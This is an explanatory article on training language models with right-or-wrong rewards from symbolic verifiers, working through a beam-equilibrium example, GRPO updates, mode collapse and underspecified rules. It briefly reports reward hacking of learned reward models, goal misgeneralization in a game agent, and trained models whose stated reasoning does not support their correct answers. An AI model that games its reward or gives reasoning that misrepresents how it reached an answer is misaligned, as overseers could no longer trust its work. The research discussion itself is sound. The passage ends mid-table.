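# What exact symbolic verifiers can and cannot specify as reward: the limits of right-or-wrong signals for teaching scientific reasoning

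## What does a symbolic verifier check, and how does its verdict become a reward?

A symbolic verifier is a program that decides by algebra, computation or logic whether an output is correct, without any learned judgement. It might test whether two formulas are equal, run code against test cases, or compare an answer in mechanics with the one an equation solver gives. Developers of language models use such programs to grade finished models and, increasingly, to train new ones. In training, the model writes many solutions to a problem, the verifier marks each one right or wrong, and the model is adjusted to make the solutions marked right more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and reward rather than by copying examples. In its basic form, the reward is binary, with 1 for an output the verifier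 accepts and 0 for one it rejects. Gupta and Joshi (2026) write in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, that this approach is now the basis of most open reasoning models, which are freely available models that work through a problem in text before they answer.

### A beam on two supports

In *BeamPERL*, Hage and Buehler (2026) trained a small language model this way on a standard exercise from first-year engineering. In one training problem, a beam of length 2L rests on a pin at x = 0 and a roller at x = 2L. The pin stops the beam from moving in any direction, while the roller only stops it from moving up or down. A load of 3P pushes down at x = 0.9L. The model has to calculate the force that each support exerts on the beam.

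The beam is at rest, so the forces on it must sum to zero, and so must the moments (a moment is the turning effect of a force, its size times its distance from a chosen point). Nothing pushes sideways, which makes the horizontal force at the pin zero. That leaves two unknown vertical forces, R₁ at the pin and R₂ at the roller, and two equations:

R₁ + R₂ − 3P = 0

R₂ · 2L − 3P · 0.9L = 0

The second equation takes moments about the pin, where R₁ has no leverage and drops out. It gives R₂ = 2.7P / 2 = 1.35P, and the first equation then gives R₁ = 3P − 1.35P = 1.65P. The pin carries a little more because the load is slightly nearer to it. The problem also states the material's stiffness and the shape of the beam's cross-section, but neither affects the answer.

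These equilibrium equations govern problems of this kind. They give the right forces wherever the supports are and however many loads the beam carries.

### From the answer to a 1 or a 0

Hage and Buehler solved their problems with SymBeam, a program for beam problems built on the algebra engine SymPy, which does algebra with symbols such as P and L. They combined three lengths, three loads and 21 load positions to get 189 different beams. A language model then phrased the question for each beam in four ways, so 756 questions share 189 exact answers. For the beam above, the stored answer is the pair 1.65P and 1.35P.

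The model being trained writes its reasoning and then a conclusion in ordinary text. The checker turns that text into a verdict in four steps.

1. It throws away everything up to the marker that closes the reasoning.
2. In what remains, it looks only inside "boxed" expressions, a typesetting command that the model's instructions reserve for the final answer.
3. It puts fractions into a standard form and picks out the numbers that multiply P.
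4. It compares those numbers with the stored ones. If every stored number has a match to within 0.0001, it returns 1, and otherwise 0.

An output that boxes 1.65P and 1.35P gets 1, as does one that boxes 33/20 P and 27/20 P. An output that has both equations right but makes an arithmetic slip in the last line, ending in 1.36P, gets 0, the same as a page of nonsense. The comparison ignores order, so an output that swapped the two reactions, giving 1.35P to the pin and 1.65P to the roller, would also get 1.

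The algebra behind such a verdict is exact, but the code that reads the answer can have errors. A checker that compares strings may treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

Some verifiers work without a stored answer. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) pairs each question with a short piece of code that checks the response. In one task, the model has to find the smallest total of any path across a grid of numbers. The code extracts the model's number, computes the smallest total itself, and compares the two. For other tasks, the code only tests whether a proposed solution obeys the rules. This is often much easier than finding a solution, as with Sudoku, and it also works for problems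 with several right answers.

Most projects add a second small reward for layout, because a checker must find an answer before it can grade it. Hage and Buehler give one third of the total reward for correct layout and two thirds for correct forces. He and colleagues instead multiply the two scores, so an output with the wrong layout gets zero reward.

### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over outputs. Given the beam question, some responses are likely and others are not. The base model is the same model before reinforcement learning begins. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy, made up of a reasoning trace (the text the model writes before its final answer) and the final answer.

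For each training question, the policy produces several rollouts, which differ because sampling is random, and the verifier accepts or rejects each one. Before the next questions, an update rule adjusts the policy's parameters to make accepted rollouts more probable and rejected ones less probable. Training uses no worked solutions. Because the verdict applies to the whole rollout, the update reinforces a bad step in an accepted rollout as much as the good steps around it.

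Hage and Buehler ran the cycle with 8 questions and 4 rollouts per question at each training step. The Chinese company DeepSeek ran it on a much larger scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question for 10,400 steps. That required more than five million verdicts, too many for human markers to supply in practice.

Researchers measure progress with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. Hage and Buehler's base model solved three of their 24 test problems on the first attempt (a pass@1 of 12.5%) and seven when it had seven attempts at each (a pass@7 of about 29%). The difference matters for training because the loop can only reinforce correct rollouts that the policy already sometimes produces.

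### What a checker may look at

The beam checker examines only the final answer. A checker could instead examine each step of the reasoning, giving the beam solution one mark for the force equation, another for the moment equation, and more for the arithmetic. A third option is to check a complete formal proof, which is written in a language such as Lean so that a program can confirm that every inference follows from the ones before.

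Outcome supervision is feedback on the final result, and process supervision is feedback on the individual steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two on a task in ordinary language, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. When a solution is wrong, outcome supervision shows only that there is a mistake, while process supervision also shows where it is. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) compares outcome supervision to learning a game where a player may be told only who won, with no comment on individual moves.

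A large practical advantage of outcome supervision is that a program can often provide it. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used competition mathematics problems whose answers a computer could check. They found no simple way to automate marking the steps, so they hired people to label each one as positive, negative or neutral. Their final dataset has 800,000 of these labels.

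Instead of a program, developers can use a learned reward model, a second neural network trained on labelled examples to score each output. An outcome reward model scores a whole solution, and a process reward model scores each step. (Some papers, including Uesato and colleagues', also call these trained models "verifiers". Here the word always means a program.) A learned model can score qualities that no program can test, such as whether a reply is helpful. But its score is only an approximation, and a policy under training tends to find outputs that score well without being good, a failure known as reward hacking. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this stage of training, recommends a program wherever the task permits one: it returns the same score every time, takes almost no compute, and can't be swayed by flattery. However, a program's reward carries little information. *VeriGate*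 (2026) points out that a reward for the final answer contains no direct information about which steps were useful. Gupta and Joshi also warn that "a verifier is not an oracle". A program can have faults of its own, so it can still reward bad outputs.

### Where the method came from

The idea was in use before it had this name. In one method that Uesato and colleagues tested in 2022, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, a program discarded those with the wrong final answer, and the researchers trained the model on solutions that remained. They credited the approach to earlier work.

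*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the update rule that many later projects use, including the beam study. GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the average for the other rollouts on the same question, which removes the need to train an extra network to predict rewards. In *DeepSeekMath*, the rewards came from a learned model that the researchers had trained on the verdicts of an answer-checking rule, not yet directly from a program's verdicts.

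Later that year *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for training language models, replaced the reward model with a function that gives a reward only when an answer is verifiably correct. This method was named RLVR. The recipe applied it to about 30,000 prompts, made up of school word problems, harder mathematics, and instructions with constraints that a program can test. Adding a learned model's scores to the program's verdict worked less well than using the verdict alone, apparently because the scores mostly added noise.

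In January 2025 *DeepSeek-R1* combined GRPO with rewards from programs on a much larger scale. One version of the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went from the base model to reinforcement learning without the usual stage of imitating example solutions. Its average pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The developers did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks, because they had seen policies exploit them in long training runs and because retraining them takes a lot of compute. They did use learned models for general helpfulness, for which they had no checking program, but only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage, because longer use risked reward hacking.

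Another reason DeepSeek rewarded only the answer was that its researchers suspected human ways of reasoning might hold a model back. They therefore rewarded correct answers "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself". But in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025), the company described final-answer rewards as something to move beyond and trained a model to find the flaws in its own proofs.

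One response that Hage and Buehler print as correct misstates the direction of a force. The problem places a downward load of 13P on a beam with a support at each end, and the supports have to push up with 6.175P and 6.825P. The trained model boxed those two numbers, but its accompanying text described the first force as pointing downward. With that force reversed, the supports would hold up the 13P load with a net force of only 0.65P, and the beam would fall. The checker compares only the numbers, which were right. Its verdict therefore doesn't show whether the model reasoned as the engineers wanted, and it is an open question whether rewarding correct answers is enough to teach that reasoning.

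## What does a reward for correct answers leave unspecified?

A reward for correct answers leaves two gaps. The trace gap is that, on a single problem, any two reasoning traces that end in the same answer get the same score, even if only one is sound. The rule gap is that, across a training set, any two rules that agree on every problem get the same score, even if they disagree on other problems. The gaps are easy to confuse because both let poor reasoning earn a 1. But more varied problems narrow only the rule gap, because each new problem can also be answered correctly through either sound or unsound reasoning.

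### One answer, many traces

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) works out what the trace gap means for a model in training. For any one problem, the verifier accepts some of the model's possible outputs and rejects the rest, so the policy's expected reward is the probability that it writes an accepted output. Any policy that writes only accepted outputs earns the maximum, 1. One such policy always writes the same accepted output, and another gives every accepted output equal probability. If the verifier accepts at least two outputs, infinitely many policies earn the maximum, and the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

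Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove the same point in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* for the reward objective behind GRPO, the update rule used in the beam study. The objective has the same value for every distribution that puts all its probability on accepted outputs.

In the beam problem, one accepted output might set up the equilibrium equations and solve them. Another might make two sign errors that cancel, and a third might guess the forces and then write a justification. A policy that always guesses correctly receives the same reward as one that always derives the answer.

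### The base model sets the balance

Developers often add a second term to the objective, a penalty for moving away from the base model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a base model a, it is

KL(π ‖ a) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / a(y)),

where the sum runs over all outputs y. For each output, the logarithm measures how much more or less probable training has made it, and the formula averages this over the outputs the policy writes. The result is zero if the policy hasn't changed and positive otherwise. Training then maximizes

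expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ a),

where β sets the price of moving away.

This objective has a single best policy. With a binary reward, that policy is the base model with the probability of every accepted output multiplied by the same factor, e^(1/β), and all probabilities then rescaled to sum to 1. As β approaches zero, the factor grows without limit and the total probability of rejected outputs goes to zero. In the limit, the policy is the base model conditioned on its output being accepted, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. One could sample from it without any training by drawing outputs from the base model and discarding the rejected ones.

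Among policies that write only accepted outputs, the filtered model is the closest to the base model in KL divergence. The objective favors it for every sufficiently small positive β, but not when β is exactly zero, because the objective is then the reward alone.

Dymetman illustrates this with a problem that has five possible outputs, three of which the verifier accepts. The last column below shows another policy from the same example.

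| Output | Reward | Base model | Filtered model | Concentrated policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.01 |

The base model is right half the time, so filtering doubles the probability of each accepted output. Output 2 is still 2.2 times as likely as output 1. The filtered model's KL divergence from the base model is log 2, or about 0.69. A policy that always wrote output 1 would get the same reward, but its divergence would be log 10, or about 2.30.

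Dymetman's outputs are abstract, but suppose output 1 is a sound derivation and outputs 2 and 3 reach the right number through a mistake. Filtering raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, and the share of all outputs that are sound from 10% to 20%. But the share of correct outputs that are sound stays at one in five. The reward removed the wrong answers, while the balance between sound and unsound traces came from the base model. If the base model had mostly written sound derivations, the same training would have kept that balance.

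A stronger penalty doesn't change the proportions among the three accepted outputs. With β at about 0.46, the best policy is right 90% of the time, and the accepted outputs have probabilities of 0.18, 0.396 and 0.324.

Some projects drop the penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that training on a binary reward can reach the same result without it. The policy learns from its own samples, so each update shifts it towards the distribution of its accepted samples. They prove that, under certain conditions, the policy converges on the accepted distribution closest to the starting model. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) also treats the current model, conditioned on acceptance, as the target, and standard reinforcement learning as a first-order approximation to matching it.

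The theorem requires the set of policies the model can represent to be convex, meaning that it contains every blend of any two of its members. Neural networks don't generally meet this condition. In Shenfeld and colleagues' supporting experiments, models trained on a binary reward without a penalty moved less far from the base model than models trained to imitate examples, and kept more of their old abilities. The experiments show that models trained this way tend to stay close to the base model, which is a weaker result than keeping the exact odds among accepted outputs.

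### Why training may collapse onto a few outputs

In practice, training often concentrates the policy on a few accepted outputs, and there are several explanations.

Dymetman's explanation starts from the limits of what a model can represent. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It can repeat a single accepted output just by making one token very likely at each position, but matching the filtered model requires the right proportions at every point where accepted outputs diverge, and some models provably can't do this. Training such a model produces some other policy, and when β is small, which policy it produces depends mostly on the acceptance rate.

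For example, the concentrated policy in the table is right 98% of the time but puts 0.88 of its probability on output 3. Dymetman compares it with a policy that is right 93% of the time and otherwise almost identical to the filtered model. If β is below about 0.064, the concentrated policy scores higher on the objective, because its five extra percentage points of accuracy outweigh the penalty for being further from the base model.

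*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) measures this narrowing with an effective number of solutions, which is the exponential of the entropy (spread) of the distribution over valid, accepted solutions. If the three accepted outputs count as three different solutions, this number is about 2.9 for the filtered model and 1.5 for the concentrated policy. The concentrated policy still gives the other solutions some probability, so "collapse" here means that they have become rare enough that they may never appear in a practical number of samples.

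Dymetman also demonstrated the collapse by training a tiny model. It writes strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and the verifier accepts the nine strings (out of 27) whose first and last symbols match. The model chooses each symbol based only on the one before, so it can't check the last symbol against the first. With β at 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can write by copying the previous symbol. With β at 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model puts about 49% on the six accepted strings other than 000, 111 and 222.

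Under the same restriction, other policies come much closer to the filtered model, and Dymetman takes this as evidence that the objective is at fault. However, one of his two comparison policies is right only about 39% of the time, so few developers would want it. The restriction doesn't fully explain the collapse either, since a version of the model that could represent the filtered model exactly still collapsed when β was small. Early updates drove it towards a single string before it got near the right balance. Starting from a policy trained with a larger β substantially reduced the problem. Dymetman presents collapse in larger models as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

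Lochab and colleagues explain how collapse can happen with no penalty at all:

1. The policy samples likely outputs more often. In the five-output example, 16 rollouts from the base model contain on average 3.5 copies of output 2 and 1.6 copies of output 1.
2. Every accepted copy gets the same upward push, so output 2 gets more than twice the total push.
3. Output 2 becomes more likely, which gives it a larger lead in the next round.
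4. Rare outputs drop out of the samples. An accepted output with a probability of 1% appears in only about 15% of groups of 16 rollouts, and it gets no upward push when it doesn't appear.

They confirmed each step in a small simulation with three correct outputs. The output with the highest initial probability came to dominate. When all three started with equal probability, chance differences in sampling determined which one dominated.

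This result appears to contradict *RL's Razor* because the two analyses model an update differently. Shenfeld and colleagues' idealized update multiplies the probability of every accepted output by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same. In Lochab and colleagues' update, the push on each output grows with its current probability, so the most probable output gains on the others.

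Researchers also disagree about what causes mode collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the expected-return objective. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) attributes it to the form of the usual penalty, which lets a policy drop most of the base model's outputs. It recommends penalties such as KL(a ‖ π), which grows sharply when the policy stops producing outputs that the base model often produced.

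The best measurements come from d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*. They built problems with several correct solutions, such as graph coloring, and a verifier that checks whether an output is correct and identifies which solution it used. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on five kinds of problem with three update rules. In 14 of the 15 combinations, the model's correct answers were less varied after training. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with a variant of GRPO, that number fell to as few as 22.

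Training can improve accuracy without causing collapse. When d'Aliberti and colleagues stored one example of each correct solution the model had found and rehearsed them all equally, both accuracy and variety improved. But this method needed the verifier to identify which solution each output used, as well as whether it was correct.

Collapse makes the trace gap matter more. If output 1 is the only sound derivation, the filtered model keeps it at one in five. In the process Lochab and colleagues describe, output 2 would tend to take over because it starts as the most likely accepted output, and sound derivations would almost disappear. If the sound derivation had started as the most likely, it would have taken over instead. The reward on this problem doesn't favor soundness in either case.

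Some evidence suggests that the balance can get worse. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) tested models on questions that combine images and text. RLVR raised the share of answers that were correct but not the share that were both correct and consistent with the model's reasoning, so a larger share of the correct answers came with reasoning that didn't support them. Filtering alone would have raised both shares in proportion. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for text. However, Dymetman's analysis treats one problem at a time, and training on many problems might favor sound traces because they succeed more often.

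### Two rules, one training set

The rule gap would remain even if every trace were a faithful account of how the model got its answer. The beam problems show why. Let the pin be at x_pin, the roller at x_roller, and a load P at x. Taking moments about the pin, as in the worked solution earlier, gives the force at the roller:

R = P · (x − x_pin) / (x_roller − x_pin)

This holds wherever the supports are. In all 189 of Hage and Buehler's training beams, however, the pin is at 0 and the roller is at L, the far end of the beam. The formula then shrinks to a template:

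right reaction = P · x / L

The template is a correct result for beams supported at their ends, and students use it too. LBCC's *Moment of force*, a page from a college textbook, places a load of 10 at a distance of 4 along a beam of length 12 and calculates the reaction at the right support as 10 × 4 / 12 = 3.33. A student could remember the pattern and forget that it came from a moment equation.

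The comparison below illustrates the rule gap and makes no claim about what any model learned.

| Supports | Load | Template | Governing rule | Reward for the template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and L | 13P at 0.55L | 7.15P | 7.15P | 1 |
| 0.1L and L | 13P at 0.55L | 7.15P | 6.5P | 0 |
| 0.1L and 0.9L | 13P at 0.5L | 6.5P | 6.5P | 1 |

The two methods agree on the first beam and on every other training beam, so a model earns full reward throughout training whether it uses the template or the governing rule. Training for longer on the same beams can't distinguish the two methods, and neither can a more precise verifier, because the template's answers on those beams are exactly right.

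Solving problems with more loads is also no evidence that a model has learned the governing rule, although these problems may look harder than the training problems. The effects of several loads add up, so the template still works if one applies it to each load and sums the results. With P at 0.25L and 2P at 0.5L on an end-supported beam, it gives 0.25P + P = 1.25P, which is correct. Moving a support is a better test, and Hage and Buehler's trained model did handle extra loads better than moved supports.

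In the second row, the pin has moved inwards and the template fails. In the third row, both supports have moved, but the template still passes. The beam and its load are symmetrical, so each support carries half the load, which is also the template's answer. For any placement of the supports away from the two ends, the template gives the right answer at exactly one load position. That position divides the beam in the same ratio as the overhangs, the lengths beyond the two supports. With overhangs of 0.1L on each side, it is the middle of the beam.

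The third row shows both the trace gap and the rule gap. The template doesn't apply to this beam, but a trace that uses it reaches the same answer as a trace that uses the equilibrium equations, so both get a reward of 1.

The rule gap is much older than RLVR. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that score about equally well on test data of the same kind as the training data. These models may behave very differently on other data. Testing the model on beams held out from the training set would not reveal the template, because those beams would also have their supports at the ends.

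Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, studied cases where a system receives correct feedback throughout training and still learns to pursue the wrong goal. In one simulated game, an agent earned points for collecting apples and lost points when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact. The researchers trained it on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. In games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed when it could have collected more apples. The scoring was correct throughout, but the agent had rarely encountered a world without monsters during training.

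*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes this kind of failure from a badly specified goal, using a game in which the agent is rewarded only for collecting a coin. The agent learned to go to the end of the level because that was strongly correlated with getting the coin during training.

If two rules earn the same reward, other factors determine which one the model learns. Shah and colleagues point to inductive biases, meaning a model's tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others, and to chance, such as the random values its parameters start from. In RLVR the base model matters too, because training can only reinforce methods that the model already sometimes uses. The model won't necessarily learn the simpler-looking method. If it was already trained on many mechanics textbooks, it might well use the equilibrium equations from the start.

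### What more varied problems change

One well-chosen problem can rule out a particular template. The beam with supports at 0.1L and L does so for P · x / L. But it leaves other wrong rules standing, such as this one:

right reaction = P · (x − x_pin) / (L − x_pin)

This formula is correct for every beam whose roller is at the far end, so it passes both the original training set and the new beam. It fails once the roller moves. With supports at 0.1L and 0.9L and a load of 13P at 0.5L, it gives 5.78P instead of 6.5P. Moving only the roller rules out both formulas. With the pin at 0 and the roller at 0.9L, each gives P · x / L, while the true force is P · x / (0.9L), so both fail for a load anywhere but at the pin. Adding more beams with their supports at the ends would not rule out either formula, because both are correct for those beams.

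Shah and colleagues found that more varied experience fixed the problem in their monster game. Agents trained on 100-step games encountered situations without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, gave a language model the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, and asked it to find two different inputs that produce a given output. On new functions of the same kind, the trained model was right about 90% of the time. In 85% of its responses it worked backwards through the function, a method the researchers call derivation. But on three of four harder sets of problems, it used derivation less than half the time and otherwise tried digits by brute force, often until it ran out of space. Its accuracy on the hardest set was 6%.

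They trained a second model on an equal mix of these problems and a different type, in which each output has exactly one possible input. Although the two models scored about the same on the original type of problem, the second used derivation almost twice as often on the harder sets and was much more accurate there.

Pang and Wang ran control experiments and concluded that variety itself was not the main reason for the improvement. They think that problems with one solution give derivation a clearer advantage over guessing. The proportions also mattered. The model used derivation most often with three single-solution problems for every original problem, but it was most accurate with equal numbers of each. The type of problem that closes a rule gap may therefore be hard to predict. In the beam case, an engineer can find it by asking which quantities never changed during training. In Pang and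 Wang's experiments, the helpful problems were less like the test than the original ones were, since they asked for a single answer and the test asked for several.

The trace gap would remain even if the training beams included every possible position for the supports and loads, so that only a method equivalent to the governing rule could be right every time. A model could still calculate each force correctly but describe an upward force as pointing down, as Hage and Buehler's model did in one response. It could also reach the right numbers by a method its written reasoning doesn't mention. Such outputs would still earn a 1 on every beam.

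## When does a right-or-wrong verdict give a model anything to learn from?

A verdict can be correct and still give the model nothing to learn from. GRPO, the update rule in the beam study, scores each rollout only relative to the other rollouts on the same question. If all of them are right or all of them are wrong, every relative score is zero, and so the update is zero.

### From verdicts to an update

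For each question, GRPO takes four steps:

1. The policy writes a group of G rollouts, and the verifier gives rollout i a reward r_i of 1 or 0.
2. The training program computes the mean and the standard deviation of the G rewards. The standard deviation measures spread. It is zero when all the rewards are equal and largest when half of them are 1.
3. Each rollout gets an advantage, A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation.
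4. The program applies A_i to every token of rollout i. A positive advantage makes each token more likely after the text that came before it, and a negative advantage makes it less likely.

Suppose two of eight rollouts on a beam problem are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

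Every token in a rollout gets the same credit. If one of the correct rollouts calls an upward force "downward", that word gets +1.73, just like the moment equation above it. If a wrong rollout sets up both equilibrium equations correctly but makes an arithmetic error in the last line, the equations get −0.58 along with the error.

Some of this misplaced credit cancels out because the eight advantages sum to zero. If all the rollouts open with the same sentence, that sentence gets no net push (ignoring differences in length, which many implementations adjust for). A step gains only if it is more common in correct rollouts than in wrong ones. But eight rollouts are a small sample. A sign error that appears in one correct rollout and one wrong one gets a net push of 1.73 − 0.58 = +1.15. A valid moment equation that appears in one correct rollout and four wrong ones gets 1.73 − 4 × 0.58, about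 −0.58, and becomes less likely.

Over many groups, good steps should be reinforced more than bad ones if they usually lead to right answers. With a weak base model they may not, because the model makes later mistakes that lead to a wrong answer. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that RLVR can then fail to learn even very simple combinations of steps.

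Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the update for a question points from its wrong rollouts towards its correct ones, and that its strength is exactly the standard deviation of the rewards. With k correct rollouts out of G, that is √(k(G − k)) / G. For groups of eight:

| Correct rollouts | Advantage of a correct one | Advantage of a wrong one | Strength of the update |
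|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

Researchers disagree about step 3. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects that dividing by the standard deviation weights questions differently depending on their difficulty, and recommends dropping the division. With the division, a group with one success in eight counts 66% as much as an evenly split group, compared with 44% without it. The extra weight from the division may be useful. In a simulated training run by Bay and Yearick, GRPO improved on the hardest problems, while the version without the division stalled on them.

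### When every rollout gets the same verdict

If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong rollouts is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

The table below gives this chance for two group sizes. Its last column gives the entropy of one verdict, a measure of information explained below.

| Success rate p | Mixed group, G = 8 | Mixed group, G = 64 | Entropy of one verdict |
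|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | nearly 100% | 1 bit |
| 0.01 | 8% | 47% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6% | 0.011 bits |

At a success rate of one in a thousand, more than 99% of groups of eight attempts produce no update, so the model is least likely to learn from the problems it most needs to learn.

Groups with no signal are common in practice. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong. In a Stanford student project, *When Does Execution Feedback Transfer?*, Yao (2026) measured the share directly on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A small model solved 40.8% of 500 puzzles at least once in eight attempts, so the other 59.2% of groups were all wrong. About 10% of attempts succeeded. If every puzzle had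 been equally hard, that rate would have left only 43% of groups all wrong. Because successes cluster on the easier problems, an estimate based on average accuracy can overstate how many groups give a signal.

If every beam problem had the base model's average success rate of 12.5%, about 41% of Hage and Buehler's four-rollout groups would contain both right and wrong answers at the start of training. Their reward also scores layout, so a group with four wrong answers can still produce an update if only some of the rollouts have the right layout. That update teaches the model about layout but not about forces. Because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, the update is as strong as one about forces would be.

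The signal also disappears when problems are too easy for the model. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems. The share of problems on which at least seven of eight rollouts were correct rose from 16.0% to 64.3%.

An all-wrong group gives no training signal because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, not because the reward is binary. Chen and colleagues also used rewards of +1 and −1 without subtracting the average. Every rollout in an all-wrong group then gets −1 and becomes less likely. The model learns which outputs to avoid, but the probability they lose may go to other wrong outputs.

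### How much one verdict can convey

The entropy of a verdict is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of a verdict measures how uncertain it is before it arrives, and limits how much it can convey, on average, to a learner that knows the success rate. At a success rate of 1%, eight verdicts convey at most 0.65 bits in total on average. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on about five million verdicts, which at no more than one bit each add up to less than 0.7 megabytes.

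This is an average over successes and failures, which convey very different amounts of information. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a success conveys about 10 bits and a failure about 0.0014, so most of the information comes from the rare successes.

The limit covers all the information a verdict conveys, much of which may be irrelevant. For a beam supported at its ends, a verdict can convey a full bit about whether an answer was right but nothing about whether the model used the equilibrium equations or the template P · x / L, since both give the same answer.

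Entropy also doesn't limit how much the model can improve. The answer to a mathematics problem already follows from the question, so the model lacks the ability to work it out. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Probe with Participation Trophies* and illustrate it with OLMo-2, a model whose developers released snapshots from throughout its training. Two snapshots each solved 3.5% of a set of artificial arithmetic problems, so at that success rate a verdict had the same entropy for both. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one snapshot reached 8.5% and the best from the other reached 55%.

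Giving a model more information than a verdict doesn't necessarily help. Yao tried to repair 800 failed Countdown attempts by telling the model what was wrong, such as the value its expression came to and the value it needed. This fixed 4.8% of them, while letting the model start over with no feedback fixed 6.9%.

### Getting more out of the verdicts

The simplest remedy is to discard uninformative groups. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps sampling questions until it has a full batch of groups that contain both right and wrong answers, a method called dynamic sampling. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with plain GRPO scored 30% on the 2024 AIME. Four other changes raised the score to 42%, and adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50%.

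The result may not carry over to other settings. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling held back further improvement once accuracy had peaked at around step 75, and that it substantially increased the computation needed for each step. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that discarding silent groups doesn't help with hard problems, because those are mostly the problems it discards. The paper proposes drawing more rollouts for them instead. By Bay and Yearick's calculation, getting 95% of the update that a very large group would give takes 11 rollouts for a problem the model solves half the time and 69 for one it solves 5% of the time.

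Developers can also choose and order problems by difficulty, so that the policy always has some it can solve occasionally. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled up to 256 solutions to each problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed. They picked 10 problems that the model could barely solve and 10 that were slightly too hard for it, had a stronger model write solutions to them, and trained the policy to imitate those solutions. They then ran GRPO on a range of problems that were hard enough to be useful but that the model solved often enough to learn from. They went through the whole cycle three times.

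Across five models and three sets of competition mathematics problems, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. But the improvement came from the ordering and the stronger model's solutions together, so it doesn't show how much training on verdicts alone could have improved the models.

### Learning from eight problems, or from wrong labels

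In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied how little supervision RLVR can work with and tested what a model gains from training on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, using GRPO with a binary reward. For each model, they removed the problems it got right in all 16 attempts or in none.

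One set of experiments varied the number of training problems from 8 to 2,048. It measured when each model's training reward first reached 99% of its maximum, a point called saturation, and how much the model had improved on other problems by then. The table below shows the results of training on eight mathematics problems. MATH-500 and AMC are mathematics tests, and SCP-Hard is a science test.

| Model | Saturation step | MATH-500 | AMC | SCP-Hard |
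|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | +29.7 points | +18.7 | +10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | +32.1 | +12.7 | +7.0 |
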